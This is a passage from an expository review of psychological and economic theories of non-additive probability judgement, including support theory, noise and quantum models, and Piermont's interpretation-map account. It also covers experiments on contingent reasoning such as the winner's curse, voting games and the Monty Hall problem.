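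The economists Bordalo and colleagues propose a related theory in *Memory and Probability* (2023). They assume that people recall experiences similar to a question's description, while other experiences interfere with that recall. People then overestimate an unlikely event that the question names and neglect one that it doesn't, which is the same contrast as between a listed cause and "all other problems". In such a theory, an untypical list could lower an estimate if people recalled unusual experiences that blocked more common ones. The theory can therefore accommodate the effect, but the direction depends on how similar people think the experiences are.

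### Quantum probability

Other researchers keep the idea that people follow consistent rules but take those rules from the mathematics of quantum physics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. Their quantum models of judgement represent a person's state of mind as a direction in a geometric space, and each answer to a question as another direction or a plane. The closer the state is to an answer, the more probable the answer. Thinking about one question moves the state, so an earlier question can change the answer to a later one.

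The whole then equals the sum of its parts plus an additional term, called interference:

P(L) = P(H, then L) + P(not H, then L) + interference.

Busemeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a person's political views. When the question is asked directly, the person is judged to be a conservative with probability 67%. If the question of whether the person is an independent comes first, the routes to "conservative" through "independent" and "not an independent" total 50%. "Moderate" has probability 0 when asked about directly, but the routes through "Democrat" and "not a Democrat" total 48%. The interference, which is the direct probability minus the total for the two routes, is +17 points for "conservative" and −48 for "moderate", so the same state of mind produces a superadditive judgement and a subadditive one.

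The approach can therefore fit unpacking effects in both directions. It also explains order effects, which the simple sampler and the noise model do not produce. In an experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues cite, 57% of participants committed the conjunction fallacy when they judged the conjunction first, and 31% when they judged it last.

This flexibility is also the main objection, because if the interference can be positive, negative or zero, a theorist who has seen the data can choose angles that match it. Busemeyer and colleagues reduce this freedom by also assuming, for example, that people consider the more likely event first and that interference disappears once they have enough experience of two events together.

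Aerts, Beltran and colleagues also use quantum methods, but in *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) they doubt that the standard quantum model can account for unpacking at all. The model requires everyone to consider the same hidden question first, although no experimenter tells them to. And if "not a Democrat" is just a less detailed version of "a Republican or an Independent", the standard rules make the probabilities of the two parts add up exactly to that of the whole.

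Their own, more general model drops this requirement by letting the rule for choosing an answer change with the options. It exactly reproduces the results of two opinion polls that asked a pair of questions in both orders. But each poll gives only six independent numbers and the model has seven parameters, so an exact fit was nearly guaranteed.

The standard quantum model makes a prediction without adjustable parameters: the share of people who answer both questions the same way, yes to both or no to both, should not depend on the order of the questions. In a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, the share was 77.9% in one order and 77.5% in the other. In a poll about two baseball players, the shares were 65.8% and 81.0%. The pollsters had given background information before each baseball question, which might explain the difference. But Aerts and colleagues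 point out that both polls strongly violate another parameter-free prediction, which background information should not affect.

### Noise against support theory

Random error and discounted evidence can both explain why people's separate probability judgements add up to too much. Bearden, Wallsten and Fox compared the two explanations in 2007. They showed that even when people's private judgements are additive, error in stating them is enough to make the stated judgements subadditive if it pushes them towards the middle of the scale. An excess in people's average answers is therefore not by itself evidence that they discount the possibilities a question groups together.

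The explanations make different predictions about what changes the size of the excess. In the noise model, it depends only on the number of parts and the noise rate, so the judged probabilities of four exhaustive majors must total 1 + 2d whatever course the student took. But typical courses produced higher totals than untypical ones (the enhancement effect). The noise model can explain this only if noise increases with the evidence, which would be odd for errors of recall. Support theory, with its falling weight, predicts the effect. However, the judged probabilities of Windschitl's four suspects totalled 132% with both weak and strong evidence, as the noise model predicts if d is 0.16.

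Judgements also depend on the number of options listed. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model in which a judgement is a mixture of support and an equal share for each listed case. The noise formula is a similar mixture, since (1 − 2d) × P + d equals (1 − 2d) × P + 2d × 1/2, but its equal share is always 1/2, as if every question had two cases. It therefore predicts that people will give a day the same probability of being the warmest of the week whether the wording suggests two cases or seven. In Ding and Feldman's survey, the seven-case wording raised the answer by ten points, a difference that a single noise rate cannot produce.

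*A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, reports judgements that total less than 100% for a complete set of possibilities. Such totals are a problem for both noise models and support theory. In a noise model with a symmetric error rate, the average total must be exactly 100% for two possibilities and above 100% for three or more. Support theory also rules out totals below 100%. Macchi and colleagues instead explain totals both above and below 100% by how much supporting evidence people gather for each possibility.

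The noise model is stronger where wording makes little difference, as when detail is added under fault-tree branches. Narens's reading of the literature suggests that most subadditivity comes from judging the parts of an event separately. If so, noise or a prior could produce much of it, and support theory would be needed mainly to explain the enhancement effect and the cases where listing an event's parts does change the answer.

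The recent debate has mostly been between the noise model and the sampler. Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, compared them as two theories in which people's underlying beliefs follow the rules of probability but their stated answers do not. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) describes both as the leading explanations of human biases and applies them to similar errors in language models' answers. Quantum modellers have meanwhile turned to memory, in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025). Choosing between noise and a prior as the explanation cannot settle the dispute with support theory, because the two make the same average predictions for lists of exclusive events.

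*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) extends the Bayesian explanation from beliefs to choices. It compares Bayesian models on judgements of relative frequency, prices for gambles and choices between gambles. If one distortion lies behind all three, subadditive beliefs and distorted decision weights may not be the separate errors that the two-stage model assumes. The options traders' results are hard to reconcile with that idea, because most of the traders priced gambles with known chances at their expected value but still gave subadditive prices for bets on stocks.

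## Experiments on hypothetical reasoning (2009 to 2024)

Most of the experiments described so far asked people how likely an event is. Economists have found related errors in games where the best choice depends on what would be true if some event held. Working that out is hypothetical reasoning, which economists also call contingent reasoning. Much of it consists of seeing that one event implies another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is. Players don't have to state a probability, so errors in putting a belief into numbers can't explain their mistakes.

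### Buying a company of unknown value

In an auction for something worth the same to everyone, such as the oil under a stretch of seabed, the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated its value most. Winning is therefore evidence that it is worth less than the winner estimated. Bidders who ignore this pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers argued in 1971 that the curse explained the poor returns on offshore oil leases.

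Samuelson and Bazerman reduced the problem to one buyer and one seller in 1985. A company is worth some whole number from 0 to 100 to its owner, with every number equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the number, and she sells if the bid is at least that high. If she accepts a bid of 60, the company is worth between 0 and 60 to her, or 30 on average. It is then worth 45 on average to the buyer, who loses 15 on average. Any bid above zero loses money on average for the same reason, so the best bid is zero, but people typically bid between 50 and 75.

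One explanation is that buyers misjudge the seller, for example by failing to see that her decision depends on what she knows. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by removing the seller. Students saw 100 cards on a screen with the values 0 to 99, which the computer then turned over and shuffled. In each round they bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Even with no seller to misjudge, average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across the sessions, and only 8% to 40% of bids were zero.

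The researchers then simplified the cards, so that 50 were worth 0 and 50 were worth 99. The only sensible bids were 0, which cost nothing, and 99, which had equal chances of losing 99 or gaining 49.5. Even if people treated the computer as a seller, the leading theories of mistaken beliefs about other players would predict bids of zero, but only between 30% and 59% of bids were zero. In another version the cards were worth 20 or 119, so that the best bid, 20, earned a small profit half of the time and people could play well without sitting out. That bid made up 49% of all bids, or 58% when the instructions included more examples.

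To check whether the high bidders simply enjoyed the gamble, the researchers described the gambles produced by four possible bids and offered them to 86 other people, without mentioning cards or bids. About 80% chose the gamble that corresponds to the best bid. The comparison isn't perfect, because these people chose only once while the bidders played 30 rounds. It still suggests that most high bidders would have rejected their own bid if they had seen it as a coin toss between losing 99 and gaining 49.5.

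### The same arithmetic without the uncertainty

To bid well, a person has to work out two outcomes for each bid and combine them. People may find this hard because there are two values to consider, or because only one of them will be real. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, separated the two difficulties. One group of online workers named a price for a single company, equally likely to be worth 20 or 120. Another group named one price for two companies, one worth 20 and the other 120, and bought each company whose value the price covered.

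| Price | Profit on the company worth 20 | Profit on the company worth 120 | Total for two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 (no sale) | 10 |
| 120 | −90 | 60 | −30 |

The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the single-company game so that the average profit from each price matched the last column. The arithmetic was therefore the same in both games, but the people with two companies faced no risk.

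Participants played 20 rounds of this kind, with varying values, and then five in which the two values were so close that the higher price was best. With values of 52 and 58, for instance, a price of 58 earns 49 in total and a price of 52 earns 26. Participants counted as successful if they bid the lower value in each of the last five rounds of the first kind and the higher value in all five of the second, which excluded anyone who always bid low. Of the 188 people with one uncertain company, 19.7% succeeded, compared with 41.5% of the 183 people with two certain ones.

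A taste for risk doesn't explain the difference. In the five rounds with close values, the higher price is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. In those rounds, 47.9% of the first group always chose it, compared with 65% of the second. When the experimenters offered the equivalent gambles directly, about 70% of each group also refused every risky one.

Even in the easiest version, where other participants knew that there was a single company and what it was worth, only 62.6% bid exactly its value in all of the last ten rounds. The share was 43 percentage points lower when there was one company of uncertain value. Uncertainty accounts for about half of this difference, and having to consider two values accounts for the rest.

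Participants also wrote advice for a future player. In the group with two companies, 52.5% mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 26.6% in the group with one. People who bid high for the uncertain company tended to write about the possible gain of 60 and ignore the possible loss of 90. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found that this difference in advice accounted for more than half of the difference in success, although people who had already found the best price may simply have written better advice. The result resembles the weaker subadditivity of frequency estimates in *Support Theory*. The theories of misread statements discussed later bear on why certainty helps.

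### A vote that counts only when others disagree

A person can fail at the company game through bad arithmetic, but the game in Esponda and Vespa's *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012, final version 2014) needs almost none. A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and the computer draws one. The participant and two computer players each vote for red or blue, and the participant wins $2 if the majority matches the ball. The participant knows how many balls of each colour are in the jar, but doesn't see the drawn ball or the other votes.

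The computer players do see the ball, and the participant knows their rule. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a stated probability and red otherwise. Suppose the jar has seven red balls and this probability is one half.

| Ball | Computers' votes | Chance | If she votes red | If she votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both red | 70% | Wins | Wins |
| Blue | Both red | 7.5% | Loses | Loses |
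| Blue | One of each | 15% | Loses | Wins |
| Blue | Both blue | 7.5% | Wins | Wins |

A vote for blue wins 92.5% of the time and a vote for red 77.5%, but she can choose correctly without these figures. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only if the ball is blue, so she should vote blue even if nine of the ten balls are red.

Participants played 45 rounds with different jars and rules, and in some rounds the colours swapped roles so that nobody could succeed by always voting blue. About 10% voted correctly from the first round to the last. From round 40 on, 19% of the 60 people who received no feedback voted correctly in every round, compared with 47% of the 58 who learned the result after each round. Most of the others voted for the more common colour in the jar, the colour that the computers were more likely to choose, or some mixture of the two. The changing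 jars don't explain the failures, because Esponda and Vespa's online appendix reports that a similar share, 49%, succeeded when every round used the jar in the table and feedback was complete.

Most participants knew the steps of the argument. When the experimenters asked whether a person's vote could change the majority if the ball was red, 104 of 118 people correctly said that it could not. Yet only five of the 76 people who had been voting wrongly began to vote correctly after this question. A full written explanation worked better, raising the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% among people without feedback, but many still failed when the colours were swapped.

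Another 58 people saw the computers' votes before casting their own. When the computers had disagreed, 78% of these participants recommended the right vote, so most people can infer the colour of the ball from a disagreement they have seen. After 93 rounds, the experimenters asked them to advise somebody who would have to vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21% gave the right advice. Most participants did not make the inference about a disagreement that might not happen, although they had made it dozens of times about disagreements they had seen.

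In a third version, the computers' votes carried no information about the ball. The participant won if at least one of the three votes matched the ball's colour, and the second computer always voted red if the first had voted blue. At least one computer therefore always voted red, so a participant who voted blue was certain to win. By round 40, 64% of 61 participants were still not consistently voting blue. The difficulty therefore goes beyond working out what better-informed people know.

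### Setting aside the cases that make no difference

Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe a later, simpler voting game. The jar has seven red balls and three blue. One computer always votes red, and the other always votes for the colour of the ball drawn. A vote for blue wins every time, and a vote for red wins 70% of the time. About 15% of people voted blue. The experimenters told other participants that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, and that otherwise the computers' shared choice would stand. This describes the same game and reveals nothing about the ball, but 54% of them voted blue.

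The new wording leaves out the cases in which the participant's choice makes no difference. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ahn and Ergin adapted for their theory of lists, leaving them out should not affect a decision. If one option is at least as good as another whether or not some event happens, it is at least as good overall. Esponda and Vespa used this principle in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2024) to study several well-known errors, including overbidding in auctions. They compared the usual version of each problem with one that directed people to the cases where their choice matters, and attributed much of each error to the difference between the two.

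One problem used in these experiments comes from Daniel Ellsberg. A jar holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One bet pays $10 if the ball is yellow or blue, and the other pays $10 if it is red or blue. Both pay if the ball is blue, so the choice should depend only on whether a person would rather bet on yellow or on red. When the experimenters told people that blue would pay $10 either way and asked them to choose between yellow and red, 42% of participants contradicted their original choice.

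This isn't clearly a mistake. A person who dislikes unknown odds may prefer "yellow or blue", because it covers exactly 60 balls, and also prefer red to yellow, because red covers exactly 30. Niederle and Vespa accept that a violation is an error of reasoning only if the person wants to obey the principle. When they wrote, nobody had directly tested whether people want to.

A similar result appeared when people chose between two bets on a ball drawn from one red, ten yellow and 89 blue. One bet paid $10 for red or yellow, the other paid $50 for yellow only, and neither paid anything for blue. About 30% of people chose differently when the experimenters set the blue balls aside. Dislike of unknown odds can't explain this, because the odds were known. Some of these people may have been nearly indifferent and answered inconsistently, as people do when they face the same question twice. The voting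 game is better evidence, because nobody has a reason to prefer a 70% chance of a prize to getting the same prize for certain.

### The Monty Hall game

The best-known puzzle of this kind is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American television show. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the player picks one. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other two doors. He always opens a door without the prize, choosing at random if neither has it. He then offers the player the chance to switch to the other closed door.

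Switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever the first pick was wrong. Suppose the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the prize is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he would have opened door 3 only half the time. The prize is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2.

In the Monty Hall problem, most people think that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize and stay with their first pick. In *The Monty Hall Dilemma* (1995), Granberg and Brown found that only 13% of 228 people switched. In Friedman's *Monty Hall's Three Doors* (1998), students played repeatedly for money and still switched less than a third of the time. The belief that the doors are equally likely doesn't fully explain these low rates, because it gives people no reason to prefer staying.

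If the player learned only that door 3 was empty, doors 1 and 2 would each have a probability of one half. Fox and Levav's model of conditional judgements gives the same answer, since a person who lists three doors and crosses one out is left with two. But the player also knows that the host opened door 3 when he might have opened door 2.

Monty Hall players see the host open a door, just as participants in the sequential voting game saw the computers disagree. Most of those participants made the right inference, but most Monty Hall players do not. The games differ in that a disagreement between the computers rules out a red ball, whereas an open door only makes one possibility likelier than another. To see this, the player has to consider what the host would have done if the prize had been elsewhere.

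### Explanations on offer by 2024

Niederle and Vespa call an error a failure of contingent thinking if a person chooses well when the problem directs her to the cases that matter, but badly when she has to find them herself. By this definition, about 40% of people in the simpler voting game failed at contingent thinking, since the new wording helped them. The 46% who still voted red must have had some other difficulty, perhaps in addition to this one. The definition identifies the error by what corrects it, so it doesn't explain why people overlook the right cases.

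Theories that people hold mistaken beliefs about other players do give a reason, but it fits these experiments poorly, since the cards had no owner and the participants knew the computers' rules. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle found more evidence against these theories in 2010. In their auction, each of two bidders saw a number from 0 to 10, and the prize was worth the higher of the two numbers. Many people bid too much. The participants then played against a computer that copied their own earlier bids. They could hardly be mistaken about this opponent, yet many overbid by about as much as before.

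Another theory, correlation neglect, is that people treat connected events as if they were independent. Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman tested it with a game about college applications. College A pays $10 and accepts test scores of 50 or more on a scale from 0 to 99. College B pays $5 and accepts scores of 45 or more, and college C pays $2.50 and accepts everyone. Participants could apply to two. The second choice matters only if A rejects the applicant, so applying to B helps only if she scores between 45 and 49, which has a probability of 5%. Applying to A and C is worth $6.25 on average, and applying to A and B $5.25. About half of the participants applied to A and B, even though they tended to prefer the safer gamble, A and C, when the experimenters presented both options as explicit gambles.

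These applicants may have believed that the two admissions were independent, or they may have known about the link but not considered what a rejection by A would imply. Niederle and Vespa point out that the two explanations call for different advice. Applicants who make the first mistake need a reminder that both colleges use the same test, while the others need to imagine that A has rejected them before they choose again.

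Li's theory of obvious dominance (2017) deals with people who can't reason case by case at all. Such a person can still recognise the best option if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative. This explains why people bid better in auctions where the price rises step by step than in sealed-bid auctions with the same best strategy. But in the simpler voting game, voting blue always wins the prize, and no other vote can do better. Blue is therefore obviously dominant, yet about 85% of people voted red.

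Theories of attention don't explain those results either. They explain why people give some cases too much weight and others too little, but they assume that people have already worked out what each case pays, so they predict the same votes however the experimenters describe the game. The participants seem to have failed earlier, when they had to combine the rules they knew to infer that a disagreement means a blue ball. Niederle and Vespa mention one attempt to model this directly, a theory by the economist Evan Piermont that describes people by which implications between events they recognise.

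## Conflated events and extra implications (2021)

Piermont (2021), in *Hypothetical Expected Utility*, explains errors of hypothetical reasoning by supposing that people mistake an event for a larger one. This confusion leads them to see implications that do not hold and makes their probabilities subadditive. The same mistake could therefore explain both the errors economists found in games and those psychologists found in probability judgements.

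### The interpretation map

Suppose a traveller is due to fly from a small island tomorrow. She knows the chances of the four possible outcomes below. But when she thinks of a storm that stops the flight, she conflates it with a storm in which the plane leaves anyway.

| Outcome | Probability | What she takes it to be |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, flight cancelled | 10% | Any storm |
| Storm, flight leaves | 10% | The same outcome |
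| Calm, flight cancelled | 5% | The same outcome |
| Calm, flight leaves | 75% | The same outcome |

Piermont describes such a person with an interpretation map, π, which sends each event H to the event π(H) that she takes it to be. She also has an ordinary additive probability, μ. If a bet is worth 1 to her when H happens and 0 otherwise, she values it at

V(H) = μ(π(H)).

The traveller takes "the flight is cancelled" to mean "the flight is cancelled or there is a storm". If she values money in proportion to its amount, she will pay 25 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the flight is cancelled, although the true chance of a cancellation is 15%.

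Piermont places three conditions on the map. First, π(H) contains every outcome in H, so a person never rules out an outcome that H allows. The traveller may count too many days as cancellations, but she never leaves out a real one.

The map is also stable, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, or π(π(H)) = π(H). If she takes "cancelled" to mean "cancelled or storm", she takes "cancelled or storm" literally and does not add calm days.

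Finally, the map respects "or":

π(H or G) = π(H) or π(G).

The traveller reads a disjunction as the disjunction of her readings of its members. This is a strong assumption, because if there are finitely many outcomes, her readings of single outcomes determine her reading of every event. The right-hand column of the table therefore determines her whole map.

### Extra implications and the bets that reveal them

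In this theory, a person thinks H implies G if every outcome in π(H) is also in π(G). The traveller reads "there is a storm" correctly but counts every storm as a cancellation, so she thinks a storm implies a cancellation, even though half of all storms don't stop the flight.

Reading events too broadly can add implications, but it can't make her miss a true one. If every outcome in H is also in G, then "H or G" is the same event as G, so the "or" condition implies that π(H) is contained in π(G).

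The traveller's bets show which implications she sees, because someone who thinks that H implies G sees no gain in adding H to a bet on G. She pays 25 cents for a ticket on "cancelled" and will pay no more for one on "cancelled or storm", although the first actually wins 15% of the time and the second 25%. In general, adding H to a bet on G changes its value to the bettor by the probability of the part of π(H) that lies outside π(G), which is zero when she sees the implication.

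The reverse also holds if she gives every outcome some probability. An experimenter can then find π(G) by adding other outcomes to a ticket on G, one at a time, and seeing which of them leave the price unchanged. Four outcomes make 15 events that could happen, so the experimenter can work out the traveller's whole map from 15 prices.

The proviso about probabilities is needed because a false belief can lead to the same prices as conflating events. Suppose another traveller wrongly believes that storms always stop flights. He gives "storm, flight leaves" no probability and "storm, flight cancelled" 20%. He too pays 25 cents for each of the two tickets, but he isn't confusing any events. His probabilities are additive, with 25% for "cancelled" and 75% for "leaves", whereas the woman gives those two events 25% and 85%. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to offer a ticket on "storm, flight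 leaves", for which he pays nothing and she pays 10 cents.

Piermont also ranks people as reasoners by the implications they see. Everyone in the theory sees all the true implications, so any extra ones are mistakes. One person reasons at least as well as another if the other sees every implication that she sees. Equivalently, the better reasoner's π(H) lies inside the worse reasoner's π(H) for every event H. This is because the better reasoner takes her π(H) and H for the same event, and so thinks that π(H) implies H. If the worse reasoner also sees that implication, his reading of H must contain hers.

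Many pairs of people cannot be ranked, because each person may conflate events that the other distinguishes. When two people can be ranked and share μ, the worse reasoner pays at least as much as the other for every ticket.

### Outcomes counted twice

The link to subadditivity takes one step. The probability μ is additive, so the probability of a union is the sum of the probabilities minus that of the overlap. By the "or" condition, the traveller's reading of "H or G" is the union of her two readings. It follows that

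V(H) + V(G) − V(H or G) = μ(π(H) and π(G)).

If H and G are exclusive, the left side should be zero, but it equals the probability of the outcomes that she counts under both events. For example, "the flight is cancelled" and "the plane leaves in a storm" are exclusive. She values the first at 25 cents, the second at 10 cents, and their disjunction at 25 cents. The two separate values add up to 10 cents more than the value of the disjunction, and this excess corresponds to the probability of the one outcome she has counted twice.

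The formula can reproduce the deaths example in *Support Theory*, where people judged the whole at 58% and its three parts at a total of 73%. Suppose that 7.5% of all deaths involved several illnesses, and that the records list all of these under "other natural causes". A person who also counts them as cancer deaths and as heart-attack deaths would answer as follows.

| Event | Share without the mixed cases | Judged probability |
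|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10.5% | 18% |
| Heart attack | 14.5% | 22% |
| Other natural causes | 25.5% | 33% |
| All natural causes | 50.5% | 58% |

She counts the mixed cases three times in the parts and once in the whole, so the sum of the parts is 15 points too high. If n parts share a block of outcomes with probability k, the excess is (n − 1) × k. This is the noise model's formula with k in place of d, and k here equals the noise rate needed in the deaths example.

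When the parts cover every possibility, their total is the average number of parts under which the person counts an outcome. The Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164% for the heart patient means that they counted an outcome under 1.64 of the four periods on average. This is easy to imagine, since a patient who dies after about a year is near the border of two periods.

Teigen's Eurovision students are harder to describe in this way. If the theory is right, their total of 554% means they read one country's victory as a victory for between five and six countries. If 20 countries had equal chances, a student could get close to that total by merging them into four groups of five and giving each country its group's 25%. But no student thought that a win for one country was a win for four others, so at best the theory describes them as behaving as if they did.

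### Monty Hall and the voting game

The theory fits the Monty Hall problem more naturally. If the player picks door 1 and the prize is there, the host can open door 2 or door 3. If the prize is behind door 2, the host must open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, the host must open door 2, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Prize behind | Host opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 |
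| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

Piermont's printed map for this problem enlarges only two events. It adds the outcome "prize behind door 1, host opens door 2" to "the host opens door 3", and makes the matching change to "the host opens door 2". This violates the "or" condition, because "the host opens door 3" is the disjunction of two single outcomes, and a player who reads both of those correctly must also read their disjunction correctly. The player would also fail to see that "the host opens door 3" implies "the host opens door 3 or the prize is behind door 3", because the map enlarges only the narrower event.

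A small repair satisfies all of Piermont's conditions. The player merges the two outcomes in which the prize is behind door 1, taking either one to mean "the prize is behind door 1". She knows that the host has a choice in that case but doesn't distinguish between its two results.

| Event | Correct probability | Value after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Prize behind door 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Host opens door 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
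| Host opens door 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Host opens door 3, prize behind door 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Host opens door 3, prize behind door 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Once the host has opened door 3, the correct chance that staying wins is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. For the player who merges the events, it is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2, the same as for switching. Before the host opens a door, she still correctly gives door 1 a 1/3 chance.

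She wrongly thinks that a prize behind door 1 implies that the host opens door 3. She values a ticket on "the host opens door 3" at 2/3, and adding "or the prize is behind door 1" doesn't raise its value to her, although it raises the true chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, she thinks that a prize behind door 1 also implies that the host opens door 2. Her values for the host opening door 2 and door 3 add up to 4/3 because she counts the 1/3 chance that the prize is behind door 1 twice.

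The theory therefore explains why players think the closed doors are equally likely, but not why most of them stay. The 2/3 is also doubtful. A player asked before the host moves would probably put the chance that he opens door 3 at one half, because nothing distinguishes it from door 2.

Merging works similarly in the simpler voting game, in which seven of the ten balls are red and the computers disagree only if the ball is blue. The player must keep in mind an outcome that the rules exclude, a red ball with disagreement, and merge it with a red ball and agreement. To her, "the computers disagree" then covers every case, and the ball is red in 70% of them. When she imagines that her vote matters, she therefore still thinks the ball is probably red and votes red. She would value a ticket on disagreement at the full $1 and one on agreement at 70 cents, so her implied probabilities for these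 two opposite events total 170%.

The players' statements don't support this account. In the original version of the game, most people knew that their vote could not matter if the ball was red. Someone who had merged the two red outcomes should have thought it could matter. The map also can't explain why the rewording that Niederle and Vespa describe helped so many voters. The rewording changed no event, so a person with a fixed map should have voted the same way under both descriptions.

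### One event under two descriptions

This last difficulty is general, because the theory is extensional. The map acts on events, so two descriptions of the same event always get the same value. The theory can explain why a person's answers for the parts add up to more than her answer for the whole, but not why a list of the parts gets a higher answer than a short description of the whole.

Rottenstreich and Tversky's homicide experiment separates these two effects. Narens gives the median answers of the 165 Stanford economics students who took part. The students judged the chance that a randomly selected death was a homicide. Some judged the general description, some a list of two kinds of homicide, and others each kind separately. A few weeks later they did the same with homicides divided in a different way.

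| Division of homicides | General description | List of the two kinds | Two separate answers, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an acquaintance or by a stranger | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| During the day or at night | 20% | 20% | 31% |

The general description and the list name the same event, so Piermont's theory requires the same answer for both. The answers match for day and night but not for acquaintance and stranger, where the list raises the answer by 5 points. Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted this difference between the two cases, because a killing by an acquaintance suggests a domestic quarrel and one by a stranger suggests an armed robbery, while mentioning day and night brings nothing new to mind.

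The theory has to explain the remaining excess of 11 points for day and night by double counting. But the overlap can't be larger than the smaller event, and the median for daytime homicide was only 10%. The one-point difference is not meaningful, because the medians come from separate groups. Still, for the theory to come close to the data, people must have counted every daytime homicide as a night-time one as well. It is much more plausible that they judged each kind without much thought about the other.

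### Opposites, conjunctions and disjunctions

The overlap formula also applies to an event and its opposite. Together they cover everything, so

V(H) + V(not H) = 1 + μ(π(H) and π(not H)).

The total is never below 100%. It equals 100% only if the two readings don't overlap, apart from outcomes with zero probability. Each reading contains everything it should, so in that case the person reads both events correctly.

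Suppose three cases are exclusive and exhaustive, and a person's answers for each case and its opposite total 100%. On this account, she reads every case correctly, so her answers for the three cases must also total 100%. Support theory allows those three answers to total much more than 100%, and most of the evidence on opposites favours it.

The conflict is clear in Koehler and colleagues' study, where students judged four possible majors. The instructions tied each answer to the answer for its opposite, yet almost all the totals for the four majors were too high. A defender of the theory could object that the opposites added up because of the instructions rather than the students' own judgement.

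Answers for a single pair of opposites that total 100% don't refute the theory. If the options traders read "above the midpoint" and "below the midpoint" correctly, those two answers total 100%. The traders could still confuse the two price ranges within each half, and their answers for four ranges could then total up to 200%. According to Narens, traders' answers typically totalled about 150% for four ranges of Microsoft's share price and about 98% for two.

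A survey by Fox and Birke raises more problems. In November 1997, they asked 200 practising lawyers about Paula Jones's sexual harassment case against President Clinton. Each lawyer judged the probability of one of six possible outcomes, and Narens reports the median judgements.

| How the case might end | Median judged probability |
|---|---|
| A verdict | 20% |
| Anything other than a verdict | 75% |
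| Settlement | 85% |
| Dismissal by a judge | 25% |
| Withdrawal of the claim | 19% |
| Immunity granted by Congress | 0% |

The median probabilities for a verdict and its opposite total 95%, which is close enough to 100% for groups of about 33 people. Those for a verdict and the four other endings total 149%, and confusion among those four endings could account for an excess of this size. But settlement alone got 85%, while "anything other than a verdict", which includes settlement, got 75%. If all the lawyers had the same map and the same μ, the theory would rule this out, because in the theory people never miss a true implication and so can't judge a part more probable than the whole that contains it. But the lawyers in each group were different people with different information, so a gap between medians is weaker evidence than a contradiction in one person's judgements would be.

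For the same reason, the theory can't produce the conjunction fallacy or the disjunction fallacy. "A and B" implies A, and A implies "A or B". The theory assumes that everyone recognises both implications, so it allows at most a tie. The traveller, for example, values "storm, flight cancelled" at 20 cents, the same as a storm. If she made random mistakes in stating her values, she might rank the conjunction higher about half of the time. The error was more common than that in the Linda problem, as was the corresponding error with "or" in Carlson and Yates's experiments.

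Piermont's paper reports no experiment. A useful one would have the same people play a voting game and judge the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, since the theory implies that people who see more false implications should also be more subadditive. Piermont last revised the paper in July 2021, and EconPapers, an index of economics research, shows one citation to it. His *Curriculum Vitae* still lists it as a working paper.

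### Reading events too narrowly

The overlap formula never gives a negative number, so the theory also can't produce superadditive judgements. Piermont therefore adds a mirror-image version, in which people take an event H for a smaller one, ρ(H). The smaller event contains only outcomes in H, applying ρ again doesn't change it, and ρ preserves "and" instead of "or". The value of a bet on H is then μ(ρ(H)).

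We can turn any broad reader into a narrow one by letting ρ(H) be everything the broad reader would not count under "not H". The traveller's narrow counterpart takes "the flight leaves" to mean "the flight leaves in calm weather", which has a probability of 75%. She reads "cancelled" correctly, at 15%. Her two probabilities total 90%, because she counts "storm, flight leaves" under neither.

She makes the same mistake about storms as the first traveller. She thinks that if the flight leaves, the weather must be calm, which is equivalent to thinking that a storm implies a cancellation. But the mistake affects her bets differently. She values a ticket on "the flight leaves" and a ticket on "the flight leaves in calm weather" at 75 cents each, because she assumes the second ticket's extra requirement will be met whenever the flight leaves. The same false implication can thus make judgements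 subadditive or superadditive, depending on whether the person reads events broadly or narrowly.

The mirror image can fit the cases where the answers for two opposites totalled less than 100%. It can't explain why a list of untypical cases lowers an answer, because it is extensional too. With McKenzie's invented diseases, the two answers tended to total more than 100% for some patients and less for others. The theory could explain this only if people switched between broad and narrow readings, and it gives no rule for when they would.

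### Mukerji and coarse perception

Economists had linked non-additive beliefs to a blurred view of events long before 2021. *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model* (Mukerji, 1996) showed that a person who knows her picture of future possibilities is incomplete will have non-additive beliefs. If she is also cautious in a certain sense, her choices may follow a known decision rule for such beliefs. The model also describes how those beliefs change as her picture becomes clearer.

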